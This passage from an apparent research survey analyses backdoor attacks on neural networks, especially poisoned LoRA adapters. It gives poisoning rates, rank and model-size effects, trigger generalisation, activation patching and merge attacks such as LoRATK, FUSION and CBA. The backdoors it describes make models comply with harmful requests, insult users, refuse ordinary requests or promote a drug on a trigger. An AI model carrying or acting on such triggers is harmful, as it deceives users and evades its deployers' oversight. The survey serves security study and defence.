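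On CIFAR-10, the best of 50 models with this backdoor had a clean accuracy of 80.2%, against 81.4% for a model without it. With the trigger, accuracy fell to 10.0%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The model without the backdoor still scored 77.8% on triggered images, so the trigger alone did not cause the drop. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues reset the weights and trained the same architecture to recognise celebrities, the backdoor remained, and the model labelled triggered faces as Will Smith, a label the attacker had not chosen. A distributor who doesn't know the final weights can make the model fail but can't pick its answer, so this attack survives retraining but lacks TrojanNet's control over the target output. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) continued this work, again with backdoors made of common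 components that persist after full retraining.

Because a checkerboard trigger is visible, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to make an invisible one in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*. They change each colour value in the image by at most one step out of 255, so that nearly all the values are even after a fixed scaling and rounding. A detector attached just before the final layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, counts the even values and adds a large number to the model's calculations if there are enough.

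Ma and colleagues report no ASR for this attack, only accuracy on the whole test set as they add the trigger to more classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 81% with no triggered classes to 73% with one and 41% with five. If the ten classes are equally common and equally easy, and the model gets every triggered image wrong, accuracy should fall to 72.9% and 40.5%, so the backdoor probably worked on almost all triggered images. The traffic-sign result is harder to explain, because adding the trigger to one class cut accuracy from 94% to 75%, although the dataset has 43 classes. Either that class made up about a fifth of the test images, or the experiment used only some of the classes, or something else went wrong. Ma and colleagues also don't give the accuracy of the unmodified models, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by adding the backdoor. Many users standardise pixel values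 before running a model, which destroys the trigger's pattern of even numbers. Ma and colleagues propose a workaround, but it failed on simpler datasets, and they tested it only on CIFAR-10.

Work from 2025 extends the idea beyond a trigger in the user's own input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds detectors to a host network that respond to how the computer does arithmetic, such as its numerical precision, and shift the model's answer to a neighbouring label. The detectors don't depend on the input, but according to the paper, their very large weights make them obvious. Childress and colleagues describe an attack on services that process several users' inputs in one batch, where a hidden path lets one user read or change another's results. They also point out that a compromised compiler or export tool could insert a branch after the developer has reviewed the source code.

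Such branches may already be in circulation. According to Childress and colleagues, a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings of all kinds, some of them for suspected architectural backdoors. One flagged file is a public model called SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues say in one place that no public analysis has shown that these branches can be triggered, but elsewhere call them the first confirmed examples. The more cautious statement is safer to rely on, because an unusual branch can have an innocent purpose.

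### The other TrojanNet

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020), also released as *TrojanNet*, describes a different attack with the same name from the same year. It hides a second network inside the weights of the first. A secret key determines how to shuffle the weights in each layer. The weights perform a public task, such as recognising objects, in their original order and a secret task when shuffled. Guo, Wu and Weinberger train both networks together, so each weight has to work in both positions.

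Sharing weights with a hidden classifier reduced accuracy only slightly. A ResNet50 trained only on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 94.45%, and one that shared its weights with a hidden traffic-sign classifier had 94.00%. There is also a proof that deciding whether some shuffling of a network performs a given secret task is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

But their method has no side network, adds no weights to the layers it shuffles, and leaves nothing frozen. In the setting they describe, a trigger in the input would not be enough to activate the hidden network, because someone with the key must first rearrange the weights. The shared name causes mistakes even in the research literature. Childress and colleagues cite this paper for a network that hides a whole classifier and responds to "a tiny pixel key", which seems to combine the two attacks.

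## How does a low-rank adapter learn to respond to a trigger?

A backdoored LoRA adapter has to learn its advertised task and the backdoor together in its low-rank matrices, A and B, while the base model's weights W stay frozen. TrojanNet, by contrast, keeps its trigger recogniser separate from the classifier it attacks.

### The training loss

Training adjusts weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer in the training data. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, describe data poisoning as a search for the weights that minimise the sum of two losses, one over clean examples and one over triggered examples. In their formula, the attacker can change every weight in the model. With an adapter, only A and B can change:

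minimise over A and B: Σ_clean L(f(x), y) + Σ_triggered L(f(T(x)), t)

L is the loss on one example, and f is the base model with (α/r)BA added to each matrix that has an adapter. As before, T(x) is the triggered input and t is the target output.

The clean sum trains the adapter to do its advertised task. It also penalises a backdoor that fires without the trigger, because the adapter would then get clean examples wrong. The triggered sum trains the adapter to produce the target output on triggered inputs. Training on the triggered sum alone could produce an adapter that outputs "benign" for every input.

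Training usually uses far fewer triggered examples than clean ones, but the triggered examples can still strongly affect what the adapter learns. Once the adapter labels most clean examples correctly and with high confidence, their losses are close to zero, so most of the remaining loss comes from triggered examples until the adapter learns those too.

This loss doesn't determine how the adapter treats phrases that resemble the trigger but don't appear in the training data. An adapter that responds only to the whole trigger could have the same loss as one that responds to a single word of it.

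### A rank-one illustration

A made-up example shows how so small an addition can change the output for one input and leave another alone. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. Without the scaling factor, the output is

h = Wx + b(a·x)

The dot product a·x is a number that measures how strongly the input x points in the direction a. The adapter multiplies b by this number and adds the result to the output.

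Suppose x consists of three numbers. The first two describe the content of a prompt, and the third is high when the trigger is present. The output h is a pair of scores, for "malicious" and "benign". A malicious prompt is (2, 1, 0) without the trigger and (2, 1, 3) with it, and the base model outputs (4, 1) in both cases. Let a = (0, 0, 1) and b = (−1, 1).

| Input | a·x | Scores (malicious, benign) | Label |
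|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, (2, 1, 0) | 0 | (4, 1) | malicious |
| Same prompt with the trigger, (2, 1, 3) | 3 | (1, 4) | benign |
| Same prompt with a close variant of the trigger, (2, 1, 2) | 2 | (2, 3) | benign |
| Same prompt with a distant variant, (2, 1, 1) | 1 | (3, 2) | malicious |

The label changes when a·x is above 1.5, so a doesn't have to be exact. If a were (0.1, 0, 1), the ordinary prompt would score (3.8, 1.2) and keep its label, so a test of clean accuracy would not detect the difference.

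Training can find such an a through small steps. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the two scores, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For one example and a step size η, training makes these changes:

change in b = −η(a·x)δ

change in a = −η(b·δ)x

On the triggered prompt, adding b to the scores lowers the loss, so b·δ is negative and training adds a multiple of (2, 1, 3) to a. On the same prompt without the trigger, adding b raises the loss, so training subtracts a multiple of (2, 1, 0) from a. If the two multiples are equal, the content cancels out and a moves along (0, 0, 3), the trigger's contribution. Lelle's training data contained pairs like this because the altered prompts were copies of originals that stayed in the data with their correct labels.

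A real adapter of rank r adds r terms of the form b(a·x) to each matrix, and Lelle's main adapters add 16 terms to each of 196 matrices. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, cite earlier research that similarly found that A extracts features from the input and B turns them into the output. That research also found that adapters performed about as well when A stayed at its random starting values and only B changed. So a real adapter may not need to learn one precise direction for the trigger, because B could combine several random directions that happen to respond to it.

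### How many altered examples it takes

Lelle started with 546 clean examples and added between 3 and 50 altered ones. In single training runs with 3, 5 and 10 altered examples, the ASR was no higher than the 1.7% baseline. Lelle then trained three adapters with different seeds for each number of altered examples from 15 to 24. The table shows some of the averages.

| Altered examples | Share of all training data | Mean ASR | Standard deviation between seeds | Mean clean accuracy |
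|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 9 points | 94.5% |
| 17 | 3.0% | 39% | 8 points | 95.1% |
| 19 | 3.4% | 56% | 6 points | 95.4% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 73% | 17 points | 96.3% |
| 22 | 3.9% | 69% | 22 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 4.0% | 92% | 2 points | 95.7% |
| 24 | 4.2% | 94% | 6 points | 95.7% |

The shares in the table are recalculated. Lelle describes 25 altered examples as 4.2% of the training set, but 25 out of 571 is 4.4%. The 4.2% figure matches 23 altered examples divided by the 546 clean ones.

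The attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply over a narrow range of example counts, but clean accuracy shows no trend. The small drop in ASR between 20 and 22 examples is well within the variation between seeds. Lelle didn't test 11 to 14 examples, so it isn't clear where the rise begins.

Lelle attributes the variation between seeds to the choice of prompts, on the theory that some malicious prompts are more effective than others for training the backdoor. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because each seed also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Testing the theory would require varying the prompts while keeping the starting weights and data order fixed.

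The backdoor that Lelle calls "coin-flip reliable", with an ASR of about 50%, may also be more useful to an attacker than it sounds. The adapter always gave its most probable answer, so the same prompt should usually get the same label each time. An attacker with a copy of the adapter could find out in advance which prompts the attack would work on.

### Rank

Lelle also trained adapters at ranks 8 and 32, with 25 altered examples and three seeds each. At rank 8, the mean ASR was 52.8%, with all three adapters between 51.7% and 55.0%. At rank 32, all three reached 100%. The 100% at rank 16 comes from a single adapter, although the average of 94% with 24 examples suggests it is typical. Halving the rank from 16 to 8 weakened the backdoor about as much as cutting the altered examples from 25 to 19.

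Lelle used the same α for both ranks, so the scaling factor α/r also differed and was twice as large at rank 8 as at rank 16. The larger factor should, if anything, have helped the rank-8 adapters learn, so it is unlikely to explain their weaker backdoor.

Liang and colleagues independently found the same trend. They trained BERT-large, an older language model, on standard text classification tasks at ranks from 4 to 512. As the rank rose, their models performed worse on triggered inputs but about equally well on clean ones. They used a lower learning rate for the high ranks, so their comparison isn't perfectly controlled either.

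Liang and colleagues argue that a low rank leaves a smaller space in which training can find a response to a trigger. For example, if A has 16 rows and its input has 1,536 numbers, the input can change in at least 1,520 independent directions without affecting the adapter's output. Their proof assumes an extremely wide network in which training hardly changes how the adapter responds to inputs. They acknowledge that real adapters depart from this assumption, and use the departure to explain one result that didn't match their theory.

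Liang and colleagues recommend using the lowest rank that still performs the task well. This would help against a data supplier, who can't choose the rank, but not against a publisher, who can. However, when the researchers flipped training labels at random, with no trigger, low-rank adapters lost more accuracy than high-rank ones.

### Model size

The attack needed fewer altered examples on a larger base model. Lelle repeated it, again at rank 16, on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which has almost five times as many weights as the 1.5B model.

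| Altered examples | Mean ASR on 7B model | Lowest and highest of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 2%, 12% |
| 5 | 26% | 3%, 58% |
| 7 | 66% | 58%, 78% |
| 10 | 85% | 75%, 98% |
| 15 | 96% | 92%, 100% |

The paper's summary reports an attack success rate of 58% with five altered examples, but that is the highest rate among three adapters. The other two reached 3% and 15%. The averages still support the claim that the 7B model learns the backdoor from less data, since the mean success rate with 15 altered examples was 96% on the 7B model and 31% on the smaller one. Mean clean accuracy was between 96.6% and 98.3%.

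Part of the effect could come from the adapter's size. The 7B model's layers are more than twice as wide, so an adapter of the same rank has more trained weights. The larger model may also learn any new rule, including a harmless one, from fewer examples.

Two models from one family can't establish a general rule about size. Li and colleagues tested a range of attacks on several models and found that effectiveness depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One of their results is consistent with Lelle's, however. Earlier research had reported that in larger models, a backdoor taught in one language transferred almost perfectly to others, but Li and colleagues found that this transfer failed completely in the models of 1 to 4 billion weights that they tested.

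### What the adapter learns to recognise

Lelle's trigger cited a section of an RFC, one of a numbered series of documents that includes the internet's technical standards. To find out what the adapters had learned from it, Lelle put 42 phrases in front of the malicious test prompts. The table shows the average ASR for each kind of phrase, for one Qwen 1.5B adapter and the strongest of the three Llama 3.2 1B adapters. All of these adapters had 25 altered examples in their training data.

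| Phrase before the prompt | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 74% |
| A different RFC, with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Another technical authority, with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Another technical authority, without a section number | 16% | 59% |
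| A section number alone | 3% | 27% |
| A legal citation | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 22% |
| A direct claim of authority | 1% | 8% |

The Qwen adapter learned to respond to "RFC" with a number after it. RFC citations without a section number mostly activated the backdoor, while citations with the trigger's structure but a different authority mostly did not. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, after the tokens, or short pieces of text, into which a language model splits its input. Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a general pattern instead, such as "a technical authority followed by a section number", because that seemed easier to fit into a low-rank update than an exact phrase.

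Adapters trained on fewer altered examples responded more narrowly. One trained on 20 had an ASR of 53% with the exact trigger and 26% with other RFC citations that included a section number. With 50, the figures were 100% and 96%. Lelle suggests that the adapter first nearly memorises the phrase, then reorganises around the single token as the training signal gets stronger. The rank-one example allows a simpler explanation. If b gets larger while a stays the same, weaker matches also change the label, so the backdoor seems to generalise more although the adapter still detects the same thing. Lelle's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because they come from only one adapter for each number of examples.

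The Llama adapters learned something else from the same data. For the strongest one, other RFC citations worked less well than citations of other authorities. Two of the three Llama adapters had learned to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger. These two had an average ASR of 84% and 90% on the 16 test phrases that began with those letters, and 6% and 10% on the other 25. Their response also depended on capitals. When the original trigger was written entirely in capitals, their ASR was 5% and 8%, while changing the capitals made no difference to a Qwen adapter trained on 50 altered examples.

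Lelle's second trigger was a longer phrase, mostly of common words, that claimed an administrator's authorisation. With 25 altered examples, adapters for Qwen 1.5B had ASRs of 67%, 82% and 90% across three seeds. For the adapter with 82%, replacing the phrase's verb or changing the code at its end lowered the ASR only to 78%. But phrases unrelated to this trigger almost never worked, and the average for every other category was at most 3%. The adapters seem to have learned to respond to a combination of several words.

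An adapter may settle on a single token when the trigger contains a rare one, and need several words when it doesn't. Attackers typically choose rare triggers, according to Cheng and colleagues. But the Llama adapters had a rare token available and used a common word instead, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Lelle says the mechanism is not understood. Even a publisher who chooses all the training data may have to test the finished adapter to find out what sets off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues likewise treat false triggering as something an attacker must trade off against ASR.

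### When the trigger resembles ordinary input

Data poisoning alone can fail if the trigger is too similar to what users normally type. *When LoRA Betrays* gives an example from image generation, in which the attacker wants "a car" to produce a car but "a cool car" to produce a cat. A standard LoRA trained on such data had an ASR of only 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on the newer Stable Diffusion XL, even though 30% of the examples contained the trigger. For Lelle's first trigger, about 4% was enough.

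The paper's explanation is that the two phrases are so close together inside the model that training pulls the adapter in opposite directions. The rank-one example behaves similarly. If the trigger raises the third number only to 0.3, then after the content cancels out, a moves along (0, 0, 0.3), a step one tenth as long as before. The direction would also need a third number above 5 to change the label. Such an adapter exists, but training takes longer to reach it, and small imbalances between the two kinds of example can more easily move a in the wrong direction.

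The attack in *When LoRA Betrays*, called MasqLoRA, deals with this by adding another term to the loss for triggered examples:

(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

s_p is the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the trigger and the target, such as "cat", and s_n is the similarity between those for the trigger and the ordinary phrase. Both range from −1 to 1. The term trains the adapter to make the trigger's vector resemble the target's and point away from the ordinary phrase's. The base model can already draw a cat when it receives the vector for "cat", so the adapter has much less to learn. MasqLoRA also gives extra weight to the early steps of image generation, which set the overall composition.

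With these changes, the ASR rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard score for how well ordinary images match their prompts was slightly lower than with a clean LoRA, at 31.4 versus 32.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32.0 versus 32.6 on XL.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the MasqLoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had almost twice as many weights as the standard poisoned one. On Stable Diffusion XL it had only about 17% more weights and the improvement was just as large, so size probably isn't the main reason for it. Adding terms to the loss like this is possible for a publisher but not for a data supplier.

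### Where in the model the backdoor acts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Lelle's adapters change four matrices in the attention part and three in the MLP. To find out which of them matter for the backdoor, Lelle used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal values with values from another run.

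Lelle first ran a clean adapter on 30 triggered malicious prompts and recorded the outputs of three of the seven matrices. Lelle then ran the backdoored adapter on the same prompts, replacing one matrix's outputs in four neighbouring layers with the recorded ones. If the replaced outputs carry the backdoor's effect, the ASR should fall below the 73% measured without any substitution. Lelle repeated this for all 25 groups of four neighbouring layers in the 28-layer model.

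| Matrix whose output Lelle replaced | Lowest ASR | Layers replaced for lowest ASR | Groups with ASR below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention "value" matrix | 47% | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |
| MLP "gate" matrix | 10% | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| MLP "down" matrix | 3% | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |

Lelle concludes that the backdoor acts mainly through the MLPs in the middle-to-late layers, roughly 14 to 25, and that the "down" matrix has the strongest effect. The conclusion about the MLPs is better supported. The "down" matrix performs the MLP's last step, so replacing its output replaces everything the MLP contributes in that layer. This would have a strong effect even if most of the learned change were in the other two MLP matrices.

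The sizes of the weight changes gave a different ranking. Across Lelle's adapters, poisoning increased the average size of the update to the "gate" matrix by 2.9%, compared with 1.9% for "down" and 0.4% for "value". In an earlier version of the paper, Lelle inferred from these figures that the backdoor ran through the "gate" matrix, but withdrew that claim after the patching experiment.

Lelle also calls the attention value pathway "causally uninvolved", which is too strong. Replacing its output in layers 20 to 23 reduced successful prompts from 22 to 14 out of 30. Attention must also carry information from the trigger at the start of the prompt to the answer after the end, because MLPs can't move information between tokens. The base model's attention weights may do this without much help from the adapter. Lelle didn't patch the other three attention matrices. Lelle also compared only one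 backdoored adapter with one clean one, so the exact layers could differ in other adapters.

### Beyond one small classifier

Most of these details come from Lelle's single-author preprint, which uses small models and one classification task with two possible answers. The task may make the attack look easier than it usually is. Cheng and colleagues suggest that language models learn to link a trigger to a target more easily in classification than in other tasks.

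Some evidence comes from models that write free text. Liang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on instructions and answers, 2% of which were altered to make the model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate (ASR) was 85%, 89% and 85% for three attacks. Their table doesn't include a baseline ASR, so it isn't clear how much of that success depends on the trigger.

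*LoRA-Patch* (2026), a study of a defence, also uses backdoored LoRA adapters for text generation. It covers five attacks and three base models, with adapters trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The attacks alter 5% of the examples, close to the 4.4% in Lelle's main experiment.

A search found no recent experiments of this kind on image classifiers or on bottleneck adapters, an older design that inserts a small network between a model's existing layers. Lelle's results on rank may not carry over to bottleneck adapters because, unlike a LoRA, they usually apply a nonlinear function between their two thin matrices. This function could set a weak response to ordinary inputs to exactly zero.

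## Can a backdoor be added to an adapter that already exists?

A publisher who wants people to download a backdoored adapter has to make it good at something. Lelle's hypothetical publisher trains the useful skill and the backdoor together, which requires training data for the skill. An attacker can also download someone else's adapter, combine it with a backdoor and publish the result. Several research groups have done this without the original training data, although the loss of accuracy varies a lot between models and tasks.

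### How two adapters combine

An adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding another matrix to it. If two adapters belong to the same base model, software can add both changes:

W′ = W + s₁ΔW_task + s₂ΔW_backdoor

ΔW_task comes from the useful adapter, or task adapter, and ΔW_backdoor from an adapter that contains the backdoor. Each is a product (α/r)BA, and s₁ and s₂ set their strengths. For an input x, the matrix's output becomes

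h = Wx + s₁ΔW_task x + s₂ΔW_backdoor x

Both behaviours survive if the last term is close to zero on ordinary inputs and large enough on triggered ones to outweigh the rest.

The made-up classifier from the rank-one illustration gives each prompt two scores, one for "malicious" and one for "benign". The base model gives a malicious prompt the scores (4, 1), with or without the trigger. The backdoor adapter adds (−3, 3) when the trigger is present and nothing otherwise. In this example, the task adapter adds (1, −1) to the scores of malicious prompts, which raises the classifier's confidence that they are malicious.

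| Merge | Malicious prompt | Same prompt with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Both adapters at full strength | (5, 0), malicious | (2, 3), benign |
| Both at half strength | (4.5, 0.5), malicious | (3, 2), malicious |
| Task adapter at double strength | (6, −1), malicious | (3, 2), malicious |
| Backdoor adapter that ignores whether the trigger is there | (2, 3), benign | (2, 3), benign |

Only the first merge preserves both behaviours. In the next two, the backdoor is too weak to change the label. In the last, the backdoor adapter responds to every prompt and ruins the classifier.

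The sum is exact for each matrix but not for the whole model. Each layer applies nonlinear functions to the altered output of earlier layers, so two adapters can interfere even if they change different matrices. Researchers therefore have to test a merged adapter to find out what it does.

Some software adds the thin matrices separately instead of adding their products. This gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

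The last two terms belong to neither adapter. In the example, the task adapter's column (1, −1) and the backdoor's column (−1, 1) would cancel, and both adapters would stop working. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) merged adapters this way. The later version of the work, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), switched to the exact sum, which stacks the thin matrices side by side. Where two rank-16 adapters change the same matrix, the merged adapter has rank 32.

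### LoRATK: one backdoor for many adapters

In LoRATK, the attacker trains one backdoor adapter and merges it with any number of task adapters. The backdoor adapter changes only the MLPs, so it has no weights in common with a task adapter that changes only attention matrices.

Liu and colleagues chose the MLPs after removing parts of finished backdoor adapters. Removing the MLP part cut the ASR from 100% to 0%, while removing other parts left it at 100%. This agrees with Lelle's finding that the backdoor acts mainly through the MLPs. The results were less clear in the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 7B. One backdoor made the model write negatively about a politician, lowering a positive-sentiment score from 76 to 32 out of 100. Removing the MLP part raised the score to 69, but removing only the attention "value" part also raised it, to 63.

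The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on everyday reasoning, programming and medical questions. The backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse ordinary requests. The table gives averages over these target outputs and over task adapters that change five different sets of matrices. Each cell shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, then the ASR.

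| How the attacker adds the backdoor | Reasoning | Programming | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on task data and altered data together | 0.1; 99.7% | 26.8; 100% | 0.2; 99.6% |
| Train a finished task adapter further on altered data | 46.3; 99.8% | 33.2; 99.9% | 41.4; 99.7% |
| Merge with a backdoor adapter that changes the same matrices | 1.7; 55.3% | 25.1; 96.4% | 4.9; 84.8% |
| Merge with a backdoor adapter that changes all matrices | 6.7; 89.5% | 16.3; 99.6% | 4.2; 98.9% |
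| Merge with an MLP-only backdoor adapter | 2.7; 95.8% | 8.8; 99.6% | 2.4; 98.0% |

The losses are relative to the task adapters without a backdoor, which scored 87.5%, 43.7% and 65.0%. The base model alone scored 70.4% on reasoning, so an MLP-only merge still gives the user most of the improvement they downloaded the adapter for.

Further training did the most damage. For one set of reasoning adapters, accuracy stayed at 86% with the harmful-request backdoor but fell to 9% with the insulting one and 4% with the refusing one. Those adapters had probably learned to insult or refuse everyone, because nothing in the altered data trained them to keep answering ordinary questions.

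Most of the MLP-only merge's loss on reasoning comes from task adapters that change only the attention "query" and "key" matrices. Without them, the loss is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for the merge that changes all matrices. Liu and colleagues counted which matrices public adapters change, and query-and-key-only adapters aren't among the four most common types for any of the four base models they examined. So the MLP-only merge would usually lose less on reasoning than the table shows, but its advantage over the other merge is also smaller.

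The ASR figures have no baseline, which matters most for harmful requests. The average can also hide failures. When both adapters changed only the "query" and "value" matrices, the ASR was 100% for harmful requests but 11% for insults and 14.5% for refusals. By contrast, the MLP-only merge with the same task adapters reached 93.5% for insults and 96% for refusals. An ordinary model would rarely respond to ordinary questions with either. In a separate test of another LoRATK variant, incomplete versions of the triggers set off the insult and refusal backdoors about 4% of the time.

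The wording of the training replies also affects how well the backdoor works after a merge. When every insulting example had the same reply, the backdoor worked almost perfectly before the merge, but merging adapters that changed the same matrices gave an ASR of only 0.6%. Varying the wording raised the ASR to 27.6%. For the merge that changes all matrices, varied wording raised the ASR from 23.3% to 87.0%.

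Results on other models were mixed. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the MLP-only merge lost 14.7 points on programming and 6.7 on medical questions, while the merge that changes all matrices lost 4.3 and 2.3 points, with about the same ASR. Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that fills in the attention matrices the task adapter leaves alone, so that the result looks like a common type of adapter. On Mistral, this variant lost 8.0 points on programming and 2.6 on medical questions. On Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, it scored 53.1% on programming, compared with 38.1% for the merge that changes all matrices, but the two were level on medical questions. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

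Li and colleagues tested LoRATK independently in May 2026, on smaller models and with compliance with harmful requests as the only target behaviour. This was the merging experiment in which Qwen3 4B Instruct stopped refusing most harmful requests, while accuracy on ordinary tasks changed by no more than about a point. The test confirms that a merge can greatly change a model's behaviour with little loss of accuracy, but it does not show that the trigger controls the change.

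### POLISHED and FUSION

Dong and colleagues compared two attacks with a baseline that inserts the trigger and the target text into ordinary training examples. The inserted text is often unrelated to the surrounding text. They argue that links between unrelated pieces of text are hard for an adapter to memorise because it has so few weights.

The first attack, POLISHED, uses a stronger language model to rewrite each altered example so that the trigger and target fit naturally into the text. The adapter can then learn the link between them as if it were knowledge about the subject. The better-written answers may also make the adapter more useful. POLISHED produces a new adapter rather than changing an existing one, so the attacker needs a suitable dataset of roughly 10,000 examples.

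FUSION is for an attacker who has no such dataset. The attacker trains an over-poisoned adapter, one with an exaggerated backdoor, on general instruction data and merges it with an existing task adapter. A term in the training loss strengthens attention between the trigger and the target while leaving other tokens almost unchanged. In the equation for merging, this should make ΔW_backdoor x large on triggered inputs and small on others.

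Dong and colleagues attacked ChatGLM2, versions of LLaMA with up to 33 billion weights, and models derived from LLaMA, such as Alpaca and Vicuna. With 5% of the data altered (492 examples), FUSION raised the rate at which a 13-billion-weight model produced the target keywords from about 50% to nearly 100%. Its attack success rate was at least 8.3% higher than the baseline's at all three sizes tested (7, 13 and 33 billion weights). On ChatGLM2, with 1% of the data altered (100 examples), adapters for medical questions recommended the attacker's drug in more than 92.5% of triggered responses.

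Dong and colleagues found that the backdoor did not make the adapters less useful in general. Backdoored adapters scored as high as clean ones for truthfulness, and both GPT-4 and human judges rated their answers as comparable or better. Liu and colleagues object that general tests can't show whether a merged adapter still performs its special task. They also point out that FUSION's supposedly unrelated training data consisted of instructions and answers, like the data used to train the models it was merged with.

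In the LoRATK experiments, the merge that changes all matrices is Liu and colleagues' version of FUSION. With an adapter that imitates a television character, it lowered the score from 26.8 to 6.1, while the MLP-only merge scored 26.2. But Liu and colleagues define their version of FUSION by the matrices it changes and don't mention the attention term when they describe the comparison, so it may not represent the full attack.

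Dong and colleagues mostly measured general ability, while Liu and colleagues mostly measured performance on the task adapter's own task. Liu and colleagues therefore provide little evidence of how a LoRATK merge affects the model's other abilities, but they did find that perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose by only 3.6% after a merge.

### CBA: merging neuron by neuron

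Like FUSION, Chen and colleagues' Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack (CBA) merges an over-poisoned adapter with a clean one, but it gives different parts of the adapters different weights.

The attacker starts with a public adapter and its documentation. A language model writes sample inputs for the adapter's task, and the adapter supplies the answers. To check how well the samples cover the task, Chen and colleagues examine what they call inline neurons, the r numbers that the matrix A passes to B. They keep each new input that strongly activates neurons that no earlier input strongly activated, and stop when new inputs no longer do this. The attacker then alters these samples, which substitute for the missing training data, and uses them to train the over-poisoned adapter.

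The poisoned adapter has a strong backdoor but tends to overfit and does worse on the original task. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate how much each inline neuron influences normal behaviour. Each neuron controls one of the r terms b(a·x) that an adapter adds to a matrix's output, so the attacker can weight the two adapters term by term. The merge gives more weight to the clean adapter's neurons where they matter most to the task, and to the poisoned adapter's neurons elsewhere. The merged adapter has the same structure as the original, so a defender can't detect the merge from its rank. The attacker can also change the balance afterwards, without retraining, to give up some ASR for fewer false activations.

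Chen and colleagues tested CBA on six public adapters for classifying text, chatting, answering medical questions, masking personal data, writing satirical news in Russian and generating database commands. They report that the adapters kept their task performance and that CBA's ASR was comparable to other attacks'. On the first four adapters, CBA reduced false activations by 50–70%. A version that reverses the weighting had the highest ASR of the attacks compared.

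These results suggest that the weighting mainly makes the backdoor more selective, not more powerful. The usefulness tests again cover each adapter's own task, but Chen and colleagues require more than accuracy on that task. They require a backdoored adapter to behave almost like the original on any input without the trigger.

According to *JailbreakLoRA*, a paper on the same threat, the attack and the useful tasks tend to interfere during training because they are largely unrelated, which is one reason such methods might be needed. In 2024, Liu and colleagues concluded that the two might be naturally separate, because removing an adapter's MLP part weakened the backdoor but left the adapter's score on mathematics questions unchanged. The later LoRATK results support both views, since merging in the same backdoor adapter did almost no harm to one task adapter but badly damaged another.

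### What the attacker needs

All four attacks require the base model and some examples of the backdoor behaviour. They differ in what else the attacker needs and in how much work each new adapter takes.

| Attack | Existing task adapter | Data for the useful task | Work for each new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLISHED | Not needed | About 10,000 examples | Rewrite the data and train |
| FUSION | Needed | None, but general instruction data | Merge |
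| LoRATK | Needed | None | Merge |
| CBA | Needed, with its documentation | None, because the attacker generates it | Generate data, train, analyse neurons and merge |

LoRATK is the easiest to repeat on a large scale, because the attacker trains the backdoor once and each further merge takes almost no computation. FUSION shares this advantage if its over-poisoned adapter works with unrelated tasks, but Liu and colleagues dispute that it does. CBA takes more work for each adapter but is designed to closely fit the one it attacks.

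These attackers don't need access to the user's computer or the original publisher's account, but they need users to choose the altered copy over the original, perhaps because it has a new name or is advertised as better. Unlike an adapter trained from scratch, an altered copy has a clean counterpart, so a user who knows which adapter it was made from could compare the two files.

### Loading several adapters or changing their strength

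A backdoor that works in the attacker's tests may fail once a user changes the adapter's strength or adds another adapter. Liu and colleagues measured how this strength affects the MLP-only merge on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Strength of task adapter | Strength of backdoor adapter | Task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 86.7% | 66.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 84.9% | 91.4% |
| 100% | 150% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
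| 100% | 200% | 64.8% | 63.7% |

A user who downloads the merged adapter can only scale both parts together. Running it at half strength corresponds to the first row, where the backdoor still works on two-thirds of triggered inputs and accuracy is slightly higher. In the last two rows, the attacker makes the backdoor stronger before release, and the ASR falls along with accuracy. Simple addition of scores would not predict the lower ASR, so the larger change probably disrupts the model in general.

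Overlap between the adapters also seems to weaken the backdoor. If this test used the same five types of task adapter as the main test, its average of 91.4% implies an ASR of only about 73% for task adapters that change every matrix, including the MLPs. For the other four types, the ASR in the main test was between 94% and 97%. Liu and colleagues raised the ASR to 95% by giving the backdoor more weight in merges with adapters that change every matrix. Most of the public adapters they counted for the three newer base models were of this type.

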